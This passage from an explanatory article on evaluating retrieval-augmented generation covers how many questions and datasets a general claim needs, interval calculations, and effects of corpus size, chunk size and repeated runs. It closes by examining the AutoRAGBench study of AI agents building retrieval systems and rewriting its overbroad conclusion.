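| Retrieval improves answers | PopQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, ASQA and TriviaQA (*BERGEN*); SimpleQA, and small models on exam questions (Xu and colleagues); BioASQ with PubMed (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | ELI5, Wizard of Wikipedia and TruthfulQA (*BERGEN*); GPT-4o on most exam questions (Xu and colleagues); 18 of 20 averages on medical multiple choice (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) |
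| Reranking helps | 47 of 60 combinations, most with weak first results (*BERGEN*); SimpleQA, by 3% to 10% (Xu and colleagues) | Exam questions, with gains of 3% at most (Xu and colleagues); two of three chemistry domains, on average (Orlova and colleagues) |
| Hybrid search helps | Retrieval on several public sets (Teixeira de Lima and colleagues); coverage of encyclopedia queries (Hussain and Nielbo) | Answers to medical questions, with tiny or negative effects (Nourbakhsh and colleagues); chemistry, with weak effects (Orlova and colleagues); students' questions (Kucia and Gawlik) |
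| More passages help | GPT-3.5 and Flan on Wikipedia questions, up to ten or more (Hsia and colleagues); Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B on medical multiple choice, up to 25 or more (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku beyond five (Hsia and colleagues); Mistral 7B beyond three (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) |
| Scores in one domain predict scores in another | Finding the right paper and stating the expected facts, in all six chemistry pairs (Orlova and colleagues) | Text similarity after training on nanozymes (Orlova and colleagues) |

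## How much evidence does a claim of generality need?

A claim that a result holds for similar questions usually needs several hundred to several thousand questions to support it. A claim that the result also holds for other documents and users needs enough datasets of different kinds, and extra questions from the same dataset can't replace them. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation usually have enough questions to detect a large gain on one dataset, but rarely enough independent datasets to support a general recommendation.

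### Uncertainty from the choice of questions

Suppose a system answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, and the 500 are a random sample of similar questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} = 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 60% plus or minus 4.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

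If two such systems answered different samples of 500 questions, the gap between them would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. It can be much smaller if they answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on a share *d* = 10%,

$$SE_{\text{gap}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500}} = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

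and a gap of 2.8 points is enough. Of the 50 questions on which they disagree, the better system would have to win 32 and lose 18.

A test of this size would still often miss a real gap of 2.8 points, because the measured gap would fall below the threshold about half the time. To detect a true gap δ 80% of the time, Miller's formula requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With 10% disagreement, that is about 870 questions for a gap of 3 points and 7,840 for a gap of 1 point.

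These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks have several questions about each document. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Comparing many systems also raises the threshold, because some gaps will look significant by chance. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the simplest correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs, raises the 2.8-point threshold above to 4.5 points. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' published scores on the MMLU exam and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison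 on a Shared Evaluation*, handles any number of systems and related questions together with a single statistical model.

### Uncertainty from the choice of datasets

An invented reranker changes the score on seven datasets by +10, +8, +4, +3, +2, −2 and −4 points. The mean gain is 3 points and the standard deviation *s*, which measures the spread, is 5. To estimate the average gain over all datasets of this kind, each dataset counts as one observation:

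$$3 \pm 2.45 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{7}} = 3 \pm 4.6$$

The multiplier is 2.45 instead of 1.96 because seven values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from −1.6 to 7.6, so the data are compatible with no average gain. Adding questions to each dataset would hardly narrow the interval if the datasets really differ this much.

A developer with one collection of documents wants to know the gain on an eighth dataset, which is even less certain:

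$$3 \pm 2.45 \times 5 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{7}} = 3 \pm 13$$

On a new dataset, the reranker could lower the score by 10 points or raise it by 16. Testing more datasets would narrow the interval for the average effect, but the range for a new dataset would still be about 10 points either way, because the reranker's effect varies that much between datasets.

Both calculations treat the seven datasets as a random sample of the uses that matter. But researchers choose datasets that are free, well known and easy to mark, so they are unlikely to include company emails or hospital records. If rerankers work better on encyclopedia articles than on emails, the whole interval is too high for emails, and the calculation won't show this.

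Datasets that share a source also count for less than their number. Suppose all seven use Wikipedia. The gain on each then has one part that all Wikipedia datasets share and another that is particular to the dataset. Averaging reduces only the particular part. If each part has a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the mean as an estimate for documents in general is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + \frac{5^2}{7}} = 5.3 \text{ points}$$

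instead of 1.9. Fewer than two independent datasets would give the same precision. The seven results can't reveal this problem, because the shared part moves them all together and adds nothing to the spread between them.

### How analysts' choices move a result

Researchers often test on a subset of the questions to save money. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines this practice in a related field, question answering about videos. The gains it measured on the first 200 questions were two to four times as large as those on all 900. To find out why, the team drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full results of one comparison. The gain on all 900 questions was 1.2 points, and only 2.8% of the subsets showed a significant difference. With 200 questions, a gap had to be roughly 6 points to be significant, so a researcher who published only significant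 results would have exaggerated the gain about fivefold.

Corpus size can also change which system performs best. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the 500 questions of EnterpriseRAG-Bench with 28 versions of its corpus, each containing the previous one. Every version included the labelled documents and a fixed set of distractors.

| System | 1,144 documents | 21,614 | 131,876 | 511,959 |
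|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that searches the files | 77.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 | 30.7 |
| BM25 | 74.7 | 64.9 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 29.9 |

The agent leads on the smallest corpus, but only within the margin of error. On the full corpus, BM25 leads by almost 20 points. BM25 beat dense retrieval at every size in the table, so a small corpus would have been enough to compare those two.

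The evidence on corpus size is also mixed. *GenTREC* (2025) reports that sampling about a fifth of an older TREC collection could substantially change the ranking of search systems. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, enlarging the corpus from 100,000 to 9.8 million documents lowered some scores but did not change the conclusions about which retrievers and agents did better.

Chunk size interacts with other settings. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) sampled 500 SQuAD questions, searched 20,958 paragraphs, and ran 56 tests with a small generator, FLAN-T5-base. The table shows four of the tests.

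| Chunk size (tokens) | Passages retrieved | Hit@k | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 79.0% | 49.6% |
| 120 | 5 | 84.2% | 19.6% |
| 140 | 4 | 82.0% | 26.0% |
| 140 | 5 | 85.0% | 45.4% |

In Muthyam's study, 140-token chunks beat 120-token chunks by 26 points with five passages, but the best exact match came from 120-token chunks with three passages. A paper that tested only one number of passages could therefore recommend either size, depending on the number it chose. The sharp drops may come from the generator's 512-token limit. The prompt put the question after the passages, so cutting a long prompt to fit the limit could have removed the question.

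Chunk size also affected which questions had an answer, because Muthyam's program discarded very short chunks. This removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions at 80 tokens but only 3 at 140. All four sizes are small compared with those in *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025), where retrieval on Natural Questions was best at 1,024 tokens. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that chunk size had almost no effect on average, but exam-style questions did best with 128 tokens and scientific queries with 2,048.

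### What repeated runs can and can't show

A random seed fixes a program's random choices, so running a system with several seeds shows how much its score varies with those choices. Muthyam ran each of four configurations with three seeds, and the standard deviation of exact match was 0.6 to 1.4 points. The seeds changed only which retrieved chunks, about 20% of them, the program deliberately replaced with random ones. The generator had no randomness, and the 500 questions stayed the same. The seeds therefore don't measure the variation from the choice of questions, which alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 points.

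A system's results can also vary when nothing is deliberately changed. *RLM-on-KG* (2026) reports that F1 varied by about 2 points either way between identical runs on 50 questions, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. In *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026), a system answered 400 Natural Questions items twice from identical passages, and an automatic judge found that about 11% of the answers differed in meaning. The two systems in the 500-question example above disagreed at the same rate, although two different answers may both be wrong.

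Ning and Li then expanded the searchable corpus from one section of a web collection to seven. Exact match fell by only 1.5 points, but for 40 of the 400 questions the system gave one consistent answer before the expansion and a different one after it. The average score can barely change even when many answers do, which matters to a company whose users rely on particular answers.

Running a system *K* times on each question reduces only part of the uncertainty. In Miller's notation,

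$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \sigma^2 / K}{n}$$

where Var(*x*) is the variation in difficulty between questions and σ² is the average variation between answers to the same question. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds. The rest depends on *n*, the number of questions.

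*LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a method for choosing between candidate answers, reports an average gain of 1.9 points of F1 over a standard method, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across three training seeds. This shows that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but not whether it would hold on other questions, because all three runs used the same ones.

### Overfitting to a public test set

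Careful researchers divide a benchmark into development data, which they use to choose settings, and test data, which they use once at the end. Choosing settings by their test scores also selects for luck, as with the 648 settings in the chemistry study. If someone tries 20 variants on the 500 questions and none is truly better than the original, the best will still appear to lead by about 2.6 points, assuming independent errors and the 1.4-point standard error above. The same happens across a research field when hundreds of teams publish only what improves the score on one public test set.

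Overfitting to the test set was a smaller problem than expected on SQuAD. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's original procedure on 48 new Wikipedia articles and tested more than 100 leaderboard models on the new questions. F1 scores on the new and original questions differed by an average of only 1.5 points, and later models, which had more chance to overfit, did not lose more than earlier ones.

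New kinds of text had a much larger effect. When the team repeated the procedure with other sources, average F1 fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their own scores fell by at most 3 points. The models' ranking mostly held, however, since scores on the original test explained 89% of the variation in scores on Amazon reviews.

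Those models date from 2020 or earlier and were given the paragraph containing the answer, so the study provides no evidence about search or about knowledge leakage in current language models.

### AutoRAGBench

AI agents can now repeat the cycle of testing and adjusting far faster than people. In *AutoRAGBench*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of a language model and the software that lets it run code. Each agent had six hours and one graphics processor to build a retrieval system from scratch for each of nine public datasets. To score each finished system, five small language models answered the test questions from the passages it retrieved.

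The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 56.1, against 44.4 for a composite that takes the best score on each dataset from 13 published human-designed methods, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to their rules. But a standard pipeline of word matching, dense retrieval and a reranker, also designed by people, averaged 46.4. Including it would raise the composite to 47.1 and reduce the agent's lead from 11.7 points to 9.0.

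| Dataset | Source of the text | Best agent | Lead over published designs | Lead over standard pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 38.6 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 65.5 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | 32.9 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia | 58.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| MultiHop-RAG | news | 63.4 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| PubMedQA | biomedical abstracts | 63.5 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
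| QASPER | research papers | 48.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| WebQSP | Freebase, a database of facts | 78.9 | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 54.9 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

The nine leads over the standard pipeline have a mean of 9.7 points and a standard deviation of 7.5, which gives an interval of 5.7 points either side of the mean. But four of the datasets use Wikipedia, and ComplexWebQuestions extends questions from WebQSP, so the nine results are not independent. Averaging within each source leaves five groups and widens the interval to 8.2 points either side. The interval still excludes zero, so the average gain is probably real, but the lead on a tenth dataset could be anywhere from about −8 to +28 points.

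Zhang and colleagues separated development from test data well. The agents received only training questions and could not access the test questions. Zhang and colleagues froze each system before scoring it and kept the five answering models out of development. Because the agents had internet access, a language model checked their logs for forbidden downloads, and people reviewed the suspicious cases.

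Some weaknesses remain. All nine test sets have been public for years, so the agents' underlying models may have seen the questions or learned from papers which methods suit each dataset. The training and test questions also come from the same benchmarks, so the scores show that the systems work on new questions of a familiar kind but not that they work on a new kind of document. The main results also come from only one build per agent and dataset. In a related test, agents set out to improve existing human designs on seven datasets, and all 14 reported builds raised the score. When the team repeated one on ComplexWebQuestions, however, the score fell by 1.4 points.

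The agents' development scores show why a separate test set is necessary. GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest median gain on its development questions, 10.0 points, but the lowest test average of the nine agents. Partway through one build, it scored 53% on 100 questions that it had used repeatedly and 35% on 100 that it had not. This looks like overfitting, but the repeated questions may also have been easier. Over 27 builds by all the agents, the median gap between used and unused questions was only 2.3 points. Where the team could check, other agents' systems also scored higher on the used questions than on the unused ones, by 3.3 points.

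### What a well-supported claim reports

The following information would let a reader judge how far a result generalises. The last column applies it to AutoRAGBench.

| Item | Purpose | AutoRAGBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target population: which documents, users and question types the claim covers | lets readers compare the test with their own case | lists its datasets but defines no population |
| Closed-book and gold-context accuracy | shows how much room there is for retrieval to help | closed-book only (25.3 on average) |
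| Scores for each dataset and question type | allows reweighting and shows reversals | each dataset, but not each question type |
| An untouched domain, tested once after all settings are final | tests the claim on a new kind of document | none |
| Intervals for questions and for datasets, separately | shows which differences could be due to chance | none for the main scores |
| Corpus size, number of runs and number of settings tried | shows how much choice and luck could have helped | corpus sizes given; one build for each main score |

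Once researchers start adjusting systems to a domain, it no longer counts as untouched. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST also published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026, with sections on choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results.

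### Costs and objections

A gold-context test needs only one extra run, and an interval needs only a short calculation. Repeated builds cost more. GPT-6.1 Sol's nine builds cost about $167 in model fees and took up to 54 hours of processor time, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cost about $487. Three builds per dataset would triple those amounts. A new domain is usually the largest expense, because someone has to collect documents and write reference answers.

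An interval calculated from hand-picked datasets can look more rigorous than it is. This is a reason to print every dataset's result and to treat the interval as the least uncertainty a reader should assume. The interval is still worth reporting, because leaving it out would not make the sample any more representative.

Even if rankings matter more than absolute scores, a paper that compares retrieval techniques has to show that its ranking holds on other datasets. Rankings can survive a change of domain, as they mostly did on SQuAD's new test sets, but that study covered models doing one reading task. Rankings of retrieval techniques have reversed between datasets much more often.

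A strict standard need not discourage small studies, because a result on one dataset is useful if the claim names that dataset. A developer choosing a system for one company doesn't need a general claim, and 100 real questions from the company's users may be enough. If two systems disagree on 10% of those questions, the test can detect a gap of about 6 percentage points.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

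Zhang and colleagues write that their results show that "LLM agents can automate effective RAG system development". The sentence doesn't limit the claim to particular agents, documents or answering models. Two of the nine agents scored below the standard pipeline, and the average agent led it by only 3.7 points. A version that the data support would be longer:

The best of nine agents built retrieval systems for nine public English datasets from five sources. With these systems, five small language models scored an average of 9.7 points higher than they did with a standard pipeline. The lead ranged from 0.9 points on Natural Questions to 21.6 on WebQSP. If the five sources are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the average lead is about 1 to 18 points. Each score comes from a single six-hour build, and the study included no private documents or larger answering models.
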